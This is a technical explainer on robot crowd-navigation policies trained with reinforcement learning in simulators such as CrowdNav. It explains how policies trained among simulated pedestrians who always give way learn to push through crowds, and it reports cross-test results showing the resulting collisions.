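# Robot navigation policies that exploit non-reactive or always-yielding simulated pedestrians

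## How do simulated pedestrians respond to a robot?

Since the late 2010s, many researchers have used reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, to teach robots to navigate crowds. They usually train the robot in a simulator where pedestrians follow a simple rule of motion. In some simulators the pedestrians step aside for the robot, and in others they ignore it. *Learning When to Adapt* (Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues, 2026) reports that a robot trained among cooperative pedestrians moves efficiently but may collide with people who do not yield, while a robot trained among pedestrians who ignore it tends to stay safe but can be needlessly cautious around people who do make room.

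Studies in this field use much the same task, in which a robot must cross a flat floor to a goal while simulated people walk nearby. Each person is a disc with a position, a velocity, a radius and a goal hidden from the robot. At every time step, the robot observes its own state and the positions of the people near it, then chooses a velocity. The rule that turns these observations into a movement is the robot's *policy*, which in this work is nearly always a neural network.

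Reinforcement learning finds a policy by scoring what the robot does. Each step of a run, or episode, earns a reward, which may be negative. *Decentralized Structural-RNN for Robot Crowd Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2020) uses a fairly typical scheme: 10 points for reaching the goal, minus 20 for hitting someone, a small penalty for coming within 25 cm of anyone, and otherwise 2 points for each metre gained towards the goal. At first the network moves the robot more or less at random. After each batch of episodes, the training program adjusts the network's weights to make actions followed by high totals more likely, then runs another batch. The total does not record who moved out of whose way, and training later exploits this omission.

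Training a policy takes many steps. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained for 20 million steps across 128 parallel copies of the simulator. At the customary quarter of a second per step, which *Hyp2Nav* (2024) adopts from earlier work, that is about 58 days of continuous driving through a crowd. A real robot would spend the early part of that time running into people. In a simulator, collisions harm no one and time runs as fast as the hardware allows. Researchers hope the trained policy will then work on a real robot, and sometimes it does. Liu and colleagues moved theirs to a TurtleBot, a small research robot, and Yao and colleagues ran theirs outdoors among pedestrians without further training, only clipping and smoothing its commands.

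### The CrowdNav simulator and its measures

One of the most widely adopted simulators is CrowdNav, a two-dimensional Python environment from *Crowd-Robot Interaction* by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018). In its original scenario, people start at random places on a circle of 4 m radius and head for the opposite side, so their paths cross near the middle. Later papers that keep this layout commonly use five people. For example, *Multi-subgoal Robot Navigation in Crowds with History Information and Interactions* (2022) uses five people and a robot, each with a radius of 0.3 m, and the robot moves at up to 1 m/s.

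Chen and colleagues gave their robot 80 possible actions, five speeds in each of 16 directions. The network first imitated 3,000 episodes steered by a hand-written collision-avoidance rule, then learned from 10,000 episodes of its own, which took about ten hours on an ordinary desktop processor. Reaching the goal earned the robot 1 point and a collision lost it 0.25. Later rewards were discounted by roughly a tenth per second, so the robot earned more by arriving sooner, and a goal reached after ten seconds counted for only about 0.35.

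The simulator has since grown more crowded. In 2020, Liu and colleagues moved it to a 12 m by 12 m square, randomised the robot's start and goal, and had people change goals occasionally and pick a new one on arrival, so that the crowd never stops moving. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Intention Aware Robot Crowd Navigation with Attention-Based Interaction Graph*, raised the number of people to as many as 20, or about one for every 7 square metres, and cut the robot's sensing range to 5 m. This setup has become standard. Yao and colleagues use it, with people's radii drawn between 0.3 and 0.5 m. Santjoko and colleagues (2026) and *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) also use it.

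Four numbers recur in the results. Yao and colleagues define them as follows:

- Success rate: the share of test episodes in which the robot reaches its goal within the time limit, here 50 seconds, without a collision.
- Collision rate: the share of episodes with at least one collision. The remaining episodes are timeouts.
- Navigation time: the average time to the goal, over successful episodes only.
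- Path length: the average distance the robot travels, over all episodes, including those that end in a crash.

The last two measures can mislead. A robot that crashes after three metres has a very short path, which lowers its average. Yao and colleagues tested several planners, including a conventional one that repeatedly solves an optimisation problem to choose its next move. When they let a fifth of the people walk at up to 2 m/s, its success rate fell from 73.76% to 49.76%, and its average path also shortened, from 20.88 m to 17.77 m. Path length is therefore meaningful only alongside the success rate. Percentages from different papers are also not directly comparable, because *Hyp2Nav* ends an episode after 30 seconds instead of 50 and other simulators use different collision thresholds.

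### ORCA: half the avoidance each

In CrowdNav, simulated pedestrians move by optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), a rule that Jur van den Berg, Stephen Guy, Ming Lin and Dinesh Manocha published in 2011. Under ORCA, two agents on a collision course each make half of the velocity change needed to avoid the collision.

Take a pedestrian with velocity v and a robot with velocity w. Whether they collide depends on the relative velocity c = v − w. Let d be the vector from the pedestrian's centre to the robot's centre, and R the sum of their radii. If both keep going, the distance between their centres after t seconds is |d − tc|, and they overlap when this is less than R. The *velocity obstacle* is the set of all relative velocities c that produce an overlap within some look-ahead time T. Dividing the condition by t turns it into

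|c − d/t| < R/t

which describes a disc with its centre at d/t and a radius of R/t. As t runs down from T towards zero, the discs grow and slide outwards along a single line. Together they fill a cone with a rounded tip, opening in the direction of the robot. A relative velocity inside the cone leads to a collision within T seconds, and one outside it does not.

If c lies inside the cone, u is the shortest vector from c to the cone's edge, which is the smallest change in relative velocity that avoids the collision. Suppose a pedestrian and a robot, each with a radius of 0.3 m, move straight at each other at 1 m/s, starting with their centres 3 m apart. Their relative velocity is 2 m/s, pointing down the middle of the cone. The sine of the angle between the middle and the side of the cone is R/|d| = 0.6/3 = 0.2. The nearest edge is therefore 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 m/s away, so u has a length of 0.4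 m/s and points almost directly sideways.

ORCA then splits u down the middle. Let n be the unit vector that points straight out of the cone at the spot where u reaches its edge. The pedestrian may choose any new velocity v′ for which

(v′ − v − u/2) · n ≥ 0

and the robot any new velocity w′ for which

(w′ − w + u/2) · n ≤ 0.

Each condition defines a half-plane, the region on one side of a straight line in velocity space. Subtracting the second from the first gives (c′ − c − u) · n ≥ 0, so the new relative velocity lies on or beyond the line tangent to the cone at c + u. The cone is convex, so no part of it extends past that line, and the two are safe for the next T seconds. They don't need to communicate, since each needs only the other's position, velocity and radius, and the guarantee that the other follows the same rule.

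In a crowd, a pedestrian has one such half-plane for each neighbour. It considers the velocities that satisfy all of them and stay within its top speed, and takes the one closest to its preferred velocity, which usually points straight towards its goal. When no velocity satisfies all the half-planes, it takes the one that violates them least.

### The social force model

The other common rule is older. Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, proposed in 1995 that people walk as if forces were acting on them. The forces stand for motivation; nobody is physically pushing. In their model a pedestrian's acceleration is a sum:

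acceleration = (v₀e − v)/τ + Σ (repulsion from each other person) + Σ (repulsion from each wall or obstacle) + Σ (attraction to friends, shop windows and the like) + random fluctuation

The first term pulls the pedestrian's velocity v back towards the desired velocity, which has speed v₀ and direction e, over a relaxation time τ. Helbing and Molnár set τ to 0.5 seconds, drew desired speeds around an average of 1.34 m/s, and capped each person's actual speed at 1.3 times their desired speed. The repulsion falls off exponentially with distance. For a stationary neighbour it is 7e^(−b/0.3) m/s², where b is the distance between the two centres in metres, which gives about 0.25 m/s² at 1 m and 0.95 m/s² at 0.6 m. If such a push lasted, it would shift the walker's velocity by the push times τ, or roughly 0.12 m/s and 0.47 m/s respectively. A moving neighbour's zone of repulsion extends forward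 over the ground it is about to cover, and repulsion from people outside a walker's 200-degree field of view is halved.

The two rules produce somewhat different crowds. Yao and colleagues plotted them side by side and found that ORCA pedestrians turn more sharply and pass closer to one another than social-force pedestrians do. The social-force crowd was also easier to drive through. The success rate of their policy, which was trained among ORCA pedestrians, rose from 96.93% to 98.96% when they tested it among social-force pedestrians instead.

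### One switch

Neither rule refers to robots, so whoever builds the simulator has to decide whether to include the robot in the rule. In both models, one setting controls this.

*Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) specifies how its ORCA simulation makes pedestrians respond to the robot or ignore it. Each pedestrian has a list of neighbours that includes the robot's current state, and to make a pedestrian ignore the robot, the program replaces that entry with a dummy placed out of range. The other people stay on the list either way. The equivalent in the social force model is an extra repulsive term for the robot, which Agrawal, Dengler and Bennewitz (2024) add and can turn off in *Evaluating Robot Influence on Pedestrian Behavior Models for Crowd Simulation and Benchmarking*.

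With the setting on, the simulated person is a *reactive pedestrian*, whose motion takes the robot into account. With it off, the person is a *non-reactive pedestrian*, who still swerves around other people but will walk straight into the robot. Papers often describe the robot instead, calling it "visible" or "invisible" to the crowd. These terms can be confusing because an invisible robot still has a body, and the simulator still counts every contact with it as a collision.

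Whether pedestrians react to the robot can vary within a crowd. Santjoko and colleagues simulate crowds in which half the people react, crowds in which reactive and non-reactive people occupy different parts of the floor, and crowds in which each person has a 5% chance of switching between the two behaviours at every time step. Pedestrians can also react in different ways. *HuNavSim* (2023), a simulator based on the social force model, has "regular" people who treat the robot as another pedestrian, and others who stop and stare at it, approach it out of curiosity or shy away from it. Its "impassive" people also react, avoiding the robot as they would an obstacle. A few simulators instead move people along recorded human paths, whatever the robot does.

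Agrawal and colleagues show that the kind of robot term a simulator uses also matters. They fitted the model to recorded pedestrians, some walking near a robot and some well away from it. For those near the robot, predicted positions were off by 0.75 m on average when the model treated the robot as another pedestrian, and by 0.59 m when it gave the robot its own repulsive force. Their simulator runs the same scene with and without the robot term, and the difference between the two sets of paths measures how far the robot pushed people off course. This is one form of *pedestrian burden*, the delay or detour that a robot's presence imposes on people.

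ORCA assumes that both agents help avoid a collision, and this assumption fails when simulated pedestrians don't react to the robot. Chen and colleagues tested a robot that also steered by ORCA. It reached its goal in 99% of 500 test runs among reactive pedestrians, but in only 43% among non-reactive ones, colliding in the other 57%. *Multi-subgoal Robot Navigation in Crowds with History Information and Interactions* reports nearly identical figures for the non-reactive case, with 43.4% success and 56.6% collisions.

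### When the robot does not do its half

Even with the switch on, a robot that follows some other policy, such as a learned one, may not make its half of the change needed to avoid a collision. If it doesn't, the pedestrian still makes its own half, and at the next time step the two are still on course to collide.

In the head-on meeting, u is 0.4 m/s and the robot holds its course. In the first step, the pedestrian changes its velocity by half of u, 0.2 m/s. The robot has contributed nothing, so 0.2 m/s is still missing. ORCA keeps no record of who did what, so it recalculates from the current velocities and again gives the pedestrian half, 0.1 m/s. In the third step it gives 0.05 m/s. After three steps, or 0.75 seconds, the pedestrian has made 0.35 of the 0.4 m/s change, and the remainder keeps halving. The rule was meant to be reciprocal, but with a robot that never gives way it produces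 an *always-yielding pedestrian*, one who does all the avoiding whenever the robot does none.

The calculation is a simplification, because it holds the geometry still while the pedestrian adjusts. In fact the two are closing at nearly 2 m/s, and as the gap shrinks the cone widens, so the pedestrian is chasing an edge that moves away from it. Working out the cone again at every step gives larger shortfalls:

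| Steps taken | Time (s) | Velocity change still missing, geometry frozen (m/s) | Still missing, gap closing (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

If the moving version is run to the end, with the pedestrian's goal straight ahead, the two discs overlap by roughly a centimetre about a second and a half after the start. A little padding around the pedestrian's radius would prevent this. But two agents on an empty floor are the easiest case. The calculation leaves out the pedestrian's top speed, which can rule out the velocity it needs, and other people, whose half-planes may block the way. A robot can therefore still hit an always-yielding pedestrian. The ORCA-steered robot among non-reactive people similarly had to do all the avoiding itself, and it collided in more than half its runs. However, it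 had to avoid five people at once, while a pedestrian has only one robot to avoid.

Social-force pedestrians also make way for the robot, though the model does not assign each agent half of the avoidance. Instead, the robot exerts a repulsive force on them that depends on its position and motion and lasts as long as it stays close. How completely they clear the way depends on the strength and range of that force.

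Some simulators make pedestrians respond to the robot by default. Debnath, Stein and Košecká (2025), in *A Hybrid Approach to Indoor Social Navigation*, built theirs on floor plans from iGibson, a collection of simulated homes. Its default setting includes the robot among the ORCA agents, so pedestrians move on the assumption that the robot will also adjust its path to avoid them. All pedestrians in the training runs behaved this way, with one to five present at a time. Debnath and colleagues point out that these pedestrians will not actively cause a collision, but that the robot can still collide with them because it does not follow ORCA itself. The paper reports results both with this setting on and with it off.

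Studies that use the 12 m square mostly make the robot invisible to the simulated pedestrians during training. Liu and colleagues did this in 2020 to stop the robot from learning to force everyone to yield, and later papers have largely followed them. Visibility can also change between training and testing. In *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception*, Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues (2026) use a version of the social force model that also tracks which way each person is facing. They hide the robot from the crowd during training so that the policy is fully responsible for avoiding people, then make it visible for the tests, which they argue is more realistic. The robot is therefore tested among people who are more accommodating than any it trained with.

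## Why does a learning robot come to push through?

Liu and colleagues made their robot invisible to the simulated crowd because they feared it would otherwise learn an "extremely aggressive policy", but they did not test whether a visible robot would learn one. The same concern appears in *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025) and *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation*. It arises because reinforcement learning treats simulated people as part of the environment, and the policy adapts to whatever they do.

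### How the crowd shapes the policy

In a state s, the best action a is the one that maximises

R(s, a) + γ × (average of V(s′))

The state s describes the robot and the people near it, and R(s, a) is the immediate reward. The next state is s′, and V(s′) is the total reward the robot can expect from then on. The discount γ (gamma) is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The average is over all the states that might come next.

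Pedestrians enter the formula through the next state, s′. Their positions in s′ depend on the rule that moves them, which may or may not include the robot. Two simulators with the same floor, goals and reward can therefore have different best policies.

If the robot holds its course in the head-on meeting from the ORCA example, a reactive pedestrian has begun to move aside by the next step. The robot will soon be past, so V(s′) is high. If the pedestrian is non-reactive, the same action leaves the robot about a second from a collision, and V(s′) is high only if the robot turns away in time.

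The robot has to estimate V from experience. Liu and colleagues trained theirs with proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm that makes an action more likely when its outcome is better than the network predicted. Early in training, the robot hits some pedestrians, because even those that always yield can't always get out of the way. The robot learns to avoid those situations.

The robot's actions contain random noise, so when it meets someone it sometimes swerves and sometimes holds its course. If the pedestrian steps aside, both actions get it to the goal, but holding course gets it there sooner and earns a slightly higher reward. Training therefore makes holding course a little more likely, over and over for millions of steps. As the robot swerves less often, it also collects less experience of the rewards that follow from swerving. The collision penalty affects the network only through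 episodes in which the robot hits someone, or through value estimates that such episodes have shaped. If the simulated people always prevent a certain kind of collision, the robot never receives the penalty for it, however large that penalty is.

An experiment by Santjoko and colleagues comes close to isolating this effect. They started with a policy that had trained for 20 million steps among non-reactive pedestrians and had learned to do all the avoiding itself. They froze its 2.5 million weights, added about 3,500 new ones, and trained only those for another 20 million steps among reactive pedestrians, with the same reward and training settings. In a reactive crowd, the average time to the goal fell from 16.24 s to 10.87 s. Changing the crowd was enough to teach the robot a more direct route.

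### What the robot earns and loses

Many later papers build on the reward functions of Chen and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues. In both, d is the gap between the robot's edge and the edge of the nearest person.

| Event | Chen and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | +1 | +10 |
| Collision | −0.25 | −20 |
| Each step spent too close to someone | d/2 − 0.1, when d is under 0.2 m | 2.5 × (d − 0.25), when d is under 0.25 m |
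| Progress towards the goal | nothing | +2 per metre |
| Making a person slow down, stop or detour | nothing | nothing |

The penalty for closeness grows as the gap shrinks. In Chen and colleagues' version, it rises from zero at 20 cm to 0.1 points per step just before contact. In Liu and colleagues' version, it rises from zero at 25 cm to 0.625 points per step, and the robot also gets no reward for progress during that step. Chen and colleagues removed the penalty when they tested with non-reactive pedestrians, so that avoiding collisions would be the only reason to keep away from people.

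Liu and colleagues' progress reward doesn't depend on the route. A robot that moves a metre away from its goal loses 2 points and gains them back when it returns. Apart from steps spent too close to someone, the total over a whole run is 2 points for each metre between start and goal, whether the robot drives straight or goes around the crowd.

Pedestrians appear in both formulas only through d. If a person stops for three seconds to let the robot by, or walks two metres further than planned, and the gap never falls below 25 cm, the robot's total reward is the same as it would have been on an empty floor.

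### When pushing through pays

A rough estimate of how much collision risk is worth taking under Liu and colleagues' reward requires travel times for a robot that pushes through and one that goes around. Santjoko and colleagues report suitable times. In a reactive crowd of 20, their policy trained with reactive pedestrians reached its goal in 10.69 s on average, while the one trained with non-reactive pedestrians took 16.24 s. Both had a top speed of 1 m/s.

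This example assumes a 10 m route, steps of 0.25 s and a discount of 0.99 per step. It also assumes that the robot progresses evenly along the way, that the detour has no collisions, and that the robot never comes within 25 cm of anyone without hitting them. The two arrivals then come after about 43 and 65 steps, when rewards count for 0.65 and 0.52 of their face value.

| Outcome | Goal | Progress | Collision | Total |
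|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes through, arrives after 10.7 s | 6.5 | 16.3 | 0 | 22.8 |
| Goes around, arrives after 16.2 s | 5.2 | 14.8 | 0 | 20.0 |
| Pushes through, hits someone halfway | 0 | 9.0 | −16.1 | −7.1 |

Pushing through successfully gains just under 3 points over the detour, and a collision halfway costs about 30 points compared with a successful push. If p is the probability of a collision, pushing pays as long as

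(1 − p) × 22.8 + p × (−7.1) > 20.0

which holds when p is below about 9.5%. In Santjoko and colleagues' reactive crowd, the reactive-trained policy collided in 0.8% of runs, far below that threshold.

The threshold applies to a whole run, in which the robot may meet several people. If it meets five on its direct route, and each is equally likely to be the one it hits, pushing through is worthwhile only if no more than about one person in fifty (2%) fails to get out of the way. In a simulator where everyone reacts, the failure rate can easily stay below that.

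The result depends heavily on the discount. Liu and colleagues' paper defines one without giving its value, and 0.99 is simply a common choice in reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues use 0.9 raised to the power of the time step multiplied by the robot's preferred speed. The published code for a follow-up paper, *Relational Graph Learning for Crowd Navigation* by Chen, Hu and colleagues (2020), sets the step to 0.25 s and the speed to 1 m/s, which gives 0.974 per step. Santjoko and colleagues also use steps of 0.25 s. With the same travel times, the threshold moves as follows:

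| Reward | Discount per step | Pushing pays while the collision risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | none | 0% |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.99 | 9.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.974 | 20% |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.974 | 30% |

Without a discount, both routes earn 30 points and the robot has no reason to take any risk. A heavier discount reduces both the reward for arriving late and any penalty several seconds ahead. The robot accepts the most risk under Chen and colleagues' reward, because the collision penalty is only a quarter of the goal reward. The result for their reward is only illustrative, since they used a smaller crowd and a shorter route.

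The penalty for closeness discourages pushing through. ORCA pedestrians leave no margin unless the simulator pads their radius, so a robot that makes them yield will often pass very near them. If the robot and a pedestrian, each with a 0.3 m radius, pass head-on with a 10 cm gap, they spend about half a second, or two steps, within 25 cm of each other. Under Liu and colleagues' reward, the robot loses up to 0.75 points in penalties and about 1 point in lost progress over those two steps. Discounting reduces the total to about 1.4 points if the pass happens halfway through a run. Two such passes would use up nearly all of the gain from pushing through, but the robot loses nothing if the pedestrian swings a little wider.

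Some newer methods add a separate safety cost. Yao and colleagues keep the rewards of 10, −20 and 2 per metre but replace the penalty for closeness with a limit on this cost. At each step, the cost is 2.5 times the robot's deepest intrusion, in metres, into the zones around people's current and predicted positions. Training raises the weight on the cost when the average total per episode exceeds the limit and lowers it when the total falls below. A limit of 0.4 allows an average of 16 cm of intrusion per episode, added up over all steps.

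The limit affects how much risk the robot takes. Yao and colleagues trained policies with limits from 0.4 to 1.2, using non-reactive pedestrians. The loosest limit cut the average time to the goal from 18.52 s to 12.97 s but raised the collision rate from 2.80% to 6.24%. The 9.5% threshold doesn't apply to these policies because their training penalizes intrusions separately.

A safety cost of this kind does not by itself remove the incentive to push through. Santjoko and colleagues trained a policy with reactive pedestrians, keeping Yao and colleagues' reward and safety cost with a limit of 0.4, and it still took the short route. This is likely because the protected zone moves with a pedestrian who steps aside, so the robot intrudes on it less than it would if the person kept walking.

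### Demonstrations and a view of the next step

Chen and colleagues' training procedure contains two further sources of reliance on pedestrians giving way. The first is that their network started from 3,000 demonstrations in which ORCA steered the robot. Like the pedestrian in the head-on example, a robot steered by ORCA leaves half of every avoidance maneuver to the other agent.

In this type of training, as Liu and colleagues describe it, the network learns to predict how much discounted reward the demonstrator, ORCA, went on to collect from each state, rather than copying ORCA's movements directly. If the pedestrians in the demonstrations react to the robot, a state in which it is heading almost straight at someone gets a fairly high value, because the other person did the rest of the avoiding. The network therefore starts its own training with an estimate that already includes other people's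 cooperation.

Demonstrations pose a different problem, since an ORCA robot collides in more than half of its runs among non-reactive pedestrians. The code by Chen, Hu and colleagues hides the robot from pedestrians by default and sets a safety space of 0.15 m for the ORCA demonstrations. The safety space makes the demonstrator turn earlier and further, but ORCA still leaves half of the larger velocity change to the pedestrian.

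Liu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning struggles to correct flaws learned from demonstrations, and they trained their own network without any. Their evidence concerns robots that freeze in dense crowds. Three older methods that start from ORCA demonstrations often ran out of time, while two networks trained from scratch did better. But those two also used a different learning algorithm and a memory of past steps, so the comparison doesn't show how much the demonstrations contributed.

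Chen and colleagues' results suggest that later training can remove the reliance on others to yield. Their network started from the same kind of demonstrations, yet it reached the goal in all 500 test runs among non-reactive pedestrians. A policy that waited for those pedestrians to yield would have kept colliding, so the network's own experience corrected the estimate. Training in a reactive crowd doesn't provide this correction, because the pedestrians do yield.

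Their results also show that a reactive crowd does not always produce a robot that drives straight through. A direct crossing of their circle is about 8 m and takes about 8 s. Their best policy took 10.59 s among reactive pedestrians and 10.46 s among non-reactive ones, so the pedestrians' cooperation saved it no time. The penalty for getting close, which applied only in the reactive crowd, may have held the robot back, as may the habits it learned from ORCA. The crowd also had only five people. A robot like this could still rely on pedestrians to do half of the avoiding in each encounter without ever looking aggressive.

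The second source of reliance is how Chen and colleagues' robot chooses an action. For each of its 80 possible velocities, it works out the state a quarter of a second later, and it picks the velocity with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted value. To do this, it needs to know where people will be. Earlier methods assumed that everyone would continue in a straight line, but during training Chen and colleagues took the true next state from the simulator.

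In a reactive crowd, the next positions the simulator gives the robot include any sidestep a person is about to make for it, so the robot never has to guess whether someone will yield in the next quarter of a second. In a head-on approach at 2 m/s, the robot and the person close half a metre in that time, and Chen and colleagues' simulated robot can change its velocity instantly. It can therefore drive at someone until they are quite close, check in the simulator whether the person is about to move, and turn only if not. On a real robot, a prediction model has to replace the simulator, as Chen and colleagues note, and its errors would matter most at these short distances.

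This second effect is probably smaller than the first, because the look-ahead covers only one step and everything later comes from the learned values. It is also easy to remove. The code by Chen, Hu and colleagues can query the simulator, but this setting is off by default, and their method predicts people's motion instead.

### Wrong pedestrians rather than a wrong reward

When a robot trained in Liu and colleagues' simulation drives at people, the problem is the simulated people, who move out of the way more reliably than real people may. The reward is sound with respect to collisions, since the penalty for hitting someone is twice the reward for reaching the goal.

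A larger penalty would do little about this. If the penalty for a collision were 200 points instead of 20, the threshold in the calculation above would fall from 9.5% to about 1.6%, still twice the 0.8% collision rate that Santjoko and colleagues measured for their reactive-trained policy among reactive pedestrians. Pushing through would therefore still earn more reward on average. The robot would probably become more careful in situations where simulated people fail to get clear, but it would learn nothing about people who don't try to move out of the way.

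The reward itself is flawed because it ignores the burden on pedestrians. Even if every real person stepped aside, a robot that always made them do so would be a nuisance. Training among non-reactive pedestrians can't correct this, because they never slow down or detour for the robot, so there is no burden to penalize. Liu and colleagues mention a related limitation of their own setup, that they have no good way to measure the robot's social awareness when it has no effect on people. Penalizing burden requires pedestrians who react, but a policy can learn to rely on those reactions.

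Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs*, avoid this problem by including a reward term for yielding, which they define as stopping and waiting when a person is very close. They point out that much earlier work left such behaviour to emerge from training. Because the term depends on what the robot itself does, it can work whether or not the simulated people react.

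Policies trained with reinforcement learning often exploit errors in their simulator. In OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek game, for example, simulated players learned to climb onto boxes and ride them across the floor to reach their opponents, which real physics would not allow. Simulated pedestrians who make way are a less obvious error, because real people sometimes do make way for robots. In the simulator where it was trained with reactive pedestrians, the robot crosses the crowd quickly and rarely hits anyone. A developer can measure how much the policy relies on people making way by running it again with pedestrians who respond differently.

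## How much do trained policies depend on people giving way?

An early sign of this dependence came from a robot steered by ORCA, which uses no learning. In tests by Chen and colleagues, its success rate was 99% among reactive pedestrians and 43% among non-reactive ones. Some of the gap may arise because they increased the robot's radius by 0.1 m in the reactive tests so that it would keep a comfortable distance.

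They put four learned methods through the same two tests:

| Method | Success, non-reactive people | Collisions, non-reactive people | Success, reactive people | Collisions, reactive people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 43% | 57% | 99% | 0% |
| CADRL | 78% | 22% | 94% | 3% |
| LSTM-RL | 95% | 3% | 98% | 2% |
| SARL | 100% | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| LM-SARL | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

CADRL, an older method, chooses its action by considering one person at a time, and LSTM-RL processes people in order of distance. Chen and colleagues' own networks, SARL and LM-SARL, weigh everyone at once, and LM-SARL adds a map of who is near whom.

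Success rates range from 43% to 100% among non-reactive people, but only from 94% to 100% among reactive people. CADRL hit someone in 22% of its runs among non-reactive people and in 3% among reactive people. When people move aside, a weak method scores almost as well as a strong one. Chen and colleagues did not report training a policy in one kind of crowd and testing it in the other, so their results don't show whether any of the policies relied on reactive people.

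### What a test in the training simulator leaves out

Researchers usually test a policy in the simulator where they trained it. They draw new starting positions and goals, so the policy can't succeed by memorising particular runs, but the pedestrians still follow the same rule. A policy that depends on people stepping aside can therefore still succeed, because the pedestrians in the test also step aside.

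A rough model shows how much this can hide. Treat each run as a single dangerous encounter, which ends in a collision only if the robot and the person both fail to avoid it. If the robot fails with probability a and the person with probability b, and the two failures are independent, then

collision rate = a × b

Suppose reactive pedestrians fail to avoid the robot 2% of the time. A robot that fails to avoid them in half of its encounters then collides in 1% of runs, and one that fails in 3% of its encounters collides in 0.06%. Both succeed in about 99% of runs or more. Non-reactive pedestrians never avoid the robot, so the collision rate equals the robot's own failure rate, and the same two robots collide in 50% and 3% of runs.

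A *cross-test* deliberately changes only how the pedestrians respond to the robot. The tester freezes the policy and keeps the floor, goals, robot and number of people the same. A full version trains one policy in each kind of crowd and tests both policies in both crowds.

### The GenSafeNav cross-test

Yao and colleagues published a full cross-test in August 2025, in an appendix to their paper on the navigation method GenSafeNav. The method was a demanding test case because they designed it to stay safe when people behave in unfamiliar ways.

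In GenSafeNav, a network predicts each person's position at each of the next five time steps. Adaptive conformal inference then uses the errors in past predictions to set a radius around each predicted position that should contain the person's true position 90% of the time. With a learning rate of 0.1, one of three that the method runs side by side, the radius grows by 9 cm when the person turns up outside it and shrinks by 1 cm when they turn up inside, so it settles where one prediction in ten misses. The policy receives these radii as inputs, and they also set the size of the zones around people's predicted positions that the safety limit protects during training.

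Yao and colleagues trained three policies for each kind of crowd, each from a different random seed. They tested every policy with five other seeds and 250 runs per seed, which gives 3,750 runs for each combination of training and test crowd. The crowd had 20 ORCA pedestrians on the usual 12 m square.

| Policy | Among reactive people | Among non-reactive people |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive-trained | 99.07% success, 0.93% collisions | 50.48% success, 49.52% collisions |
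| Non-reactive-trained | 99.92% success, 0.08% collisions | 96.93% success, 2.93% collisions |

The reactive-trained policy's collision rate rose from about one in a hundred runs to one in two. All of its failures were collisions rather than timeouts. The three training seeds gave almost the same result, with a standard deviation of 0.49 percentage points, so an unlucky training run can't explain the increase.

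The non-reactive-trained policy is safer in both crowds, including the one where the other policy trained. A developer who tested each policy only in its own training crowd would have wrongly picked the reactive-trained policy, which scored 99.07% against 96.93%.

These figures also fit the rough model. Dividing each policy's collision rate among reactive people by its rate among non-reactive people gives an estimate of b, the share of dangerous encounters that reactive pedestrians fail to resolve. The estimate is 1.9% for the reactive-trained policy and 2.7% for the other, though the second figure is based on about three collisions. Reactive ORCA pedestrians therefore prevented roughly 98% of the collisions either policy would otherwise have had. The two policies' collision rates differ by almost 47 percentage points when people ignore the robot, but by less than one when people react.

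The drop is also large compared with the effects of the other changes Yao and colleagues tried. The reactive-trained policy lost 48.59 points of success when people stopped reacting to the robot. The non-reactive-trained policy lost 9.76 points when a fifth of the people could walk at up to 2 m/s, and 2.8 points when people walked in tight groups. Yao and colleagues did not run the reactive-trained policy in the other tests, so how it performs around fast walkers or groups is unknown.

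The uncertainty margins and the safety limit did not prevent the failure, probably because neither accounts for who gives way. The margin around a person grows when their movements are hard to predict. Someone who ignores the robot and keeps walking towards it may be easy to predict, in which case the margin stays small. Santjoko and colleagues describe the opposite error: a person who yields departs from the forecast, so the margin can widen around someone who is clearing the way. The safety limit applies only during training, and nothing in the method checks afterwards whether the robot is still within it.

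*SoNIC* (2024), an earlier version of the same work, noted that policies trained with an invisible robot adapt to a visible one but that "the reverse is not true". The two papers describe one line of experiments, so they should count as one piece of evidence.

The effect runs in one direction, so it matters which half of a cross-test a paper includes. Vaglio and colleagues trained their robot among people who ignored it and tested it among people who reacted. Their best policy succeeded in 95.1% of runs, but the reacting crowd is the easier of the two, so the figure doesn't show how well the robot avoids people on its own.

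### Mixed crowds

Santjoko and colleagues repeated the test in October 2026 and added three crowds between the two extremes. They trained with GenSafeNav's network, reward and safety limit, again among 20 ORCA pedestrians. Their robot was wider, with a radius of 0.3 m instead of 0.2 m, and no pedestrian walked faster than 1 m/s, while some of Yao and colleagues' pedestrians could reach 1.5 m/s. Each success rate below comes from 1,250 runs. The table also includes two hand-designed planners, ORCA and BRNE.

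| Crowd | Reactive-trained | Non-reactive-trained | ORCA | BRNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reactive | 99.20% | 100.00% | 93.12% | 86.80% |
| Half reactive, mixed together | 82.40% | 98.56% | 83.68% | 43.36% |
| Reactive and non-reactive in separate areas | 82.88% | 97.12% | 89.60% | 65.12% |
| People switch between the two at random | 81.84% | 98.88% | 82.56% | 47.84% |
| All non-reactive | 59.52% | 97.20% | 66.40% | 23.04% |

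The policy trained with reactive pedestrians lost about 40 points between the first row and the last, somewhat less than in Yao and colleagues' test. Slower pedestrians may explain the difference, since they give the robot more time, but no experiment has isolated the effect of pedestrian speed.

The policy hardly changed its route when people stopped making way. Over its successful runs, the average path grew from 10.66 m among reactive people to 11.58 m among non-reactive ones. The policy trained among non-reactive people travelled more than 16 m in both crowds, a drawback discussed in the next section.

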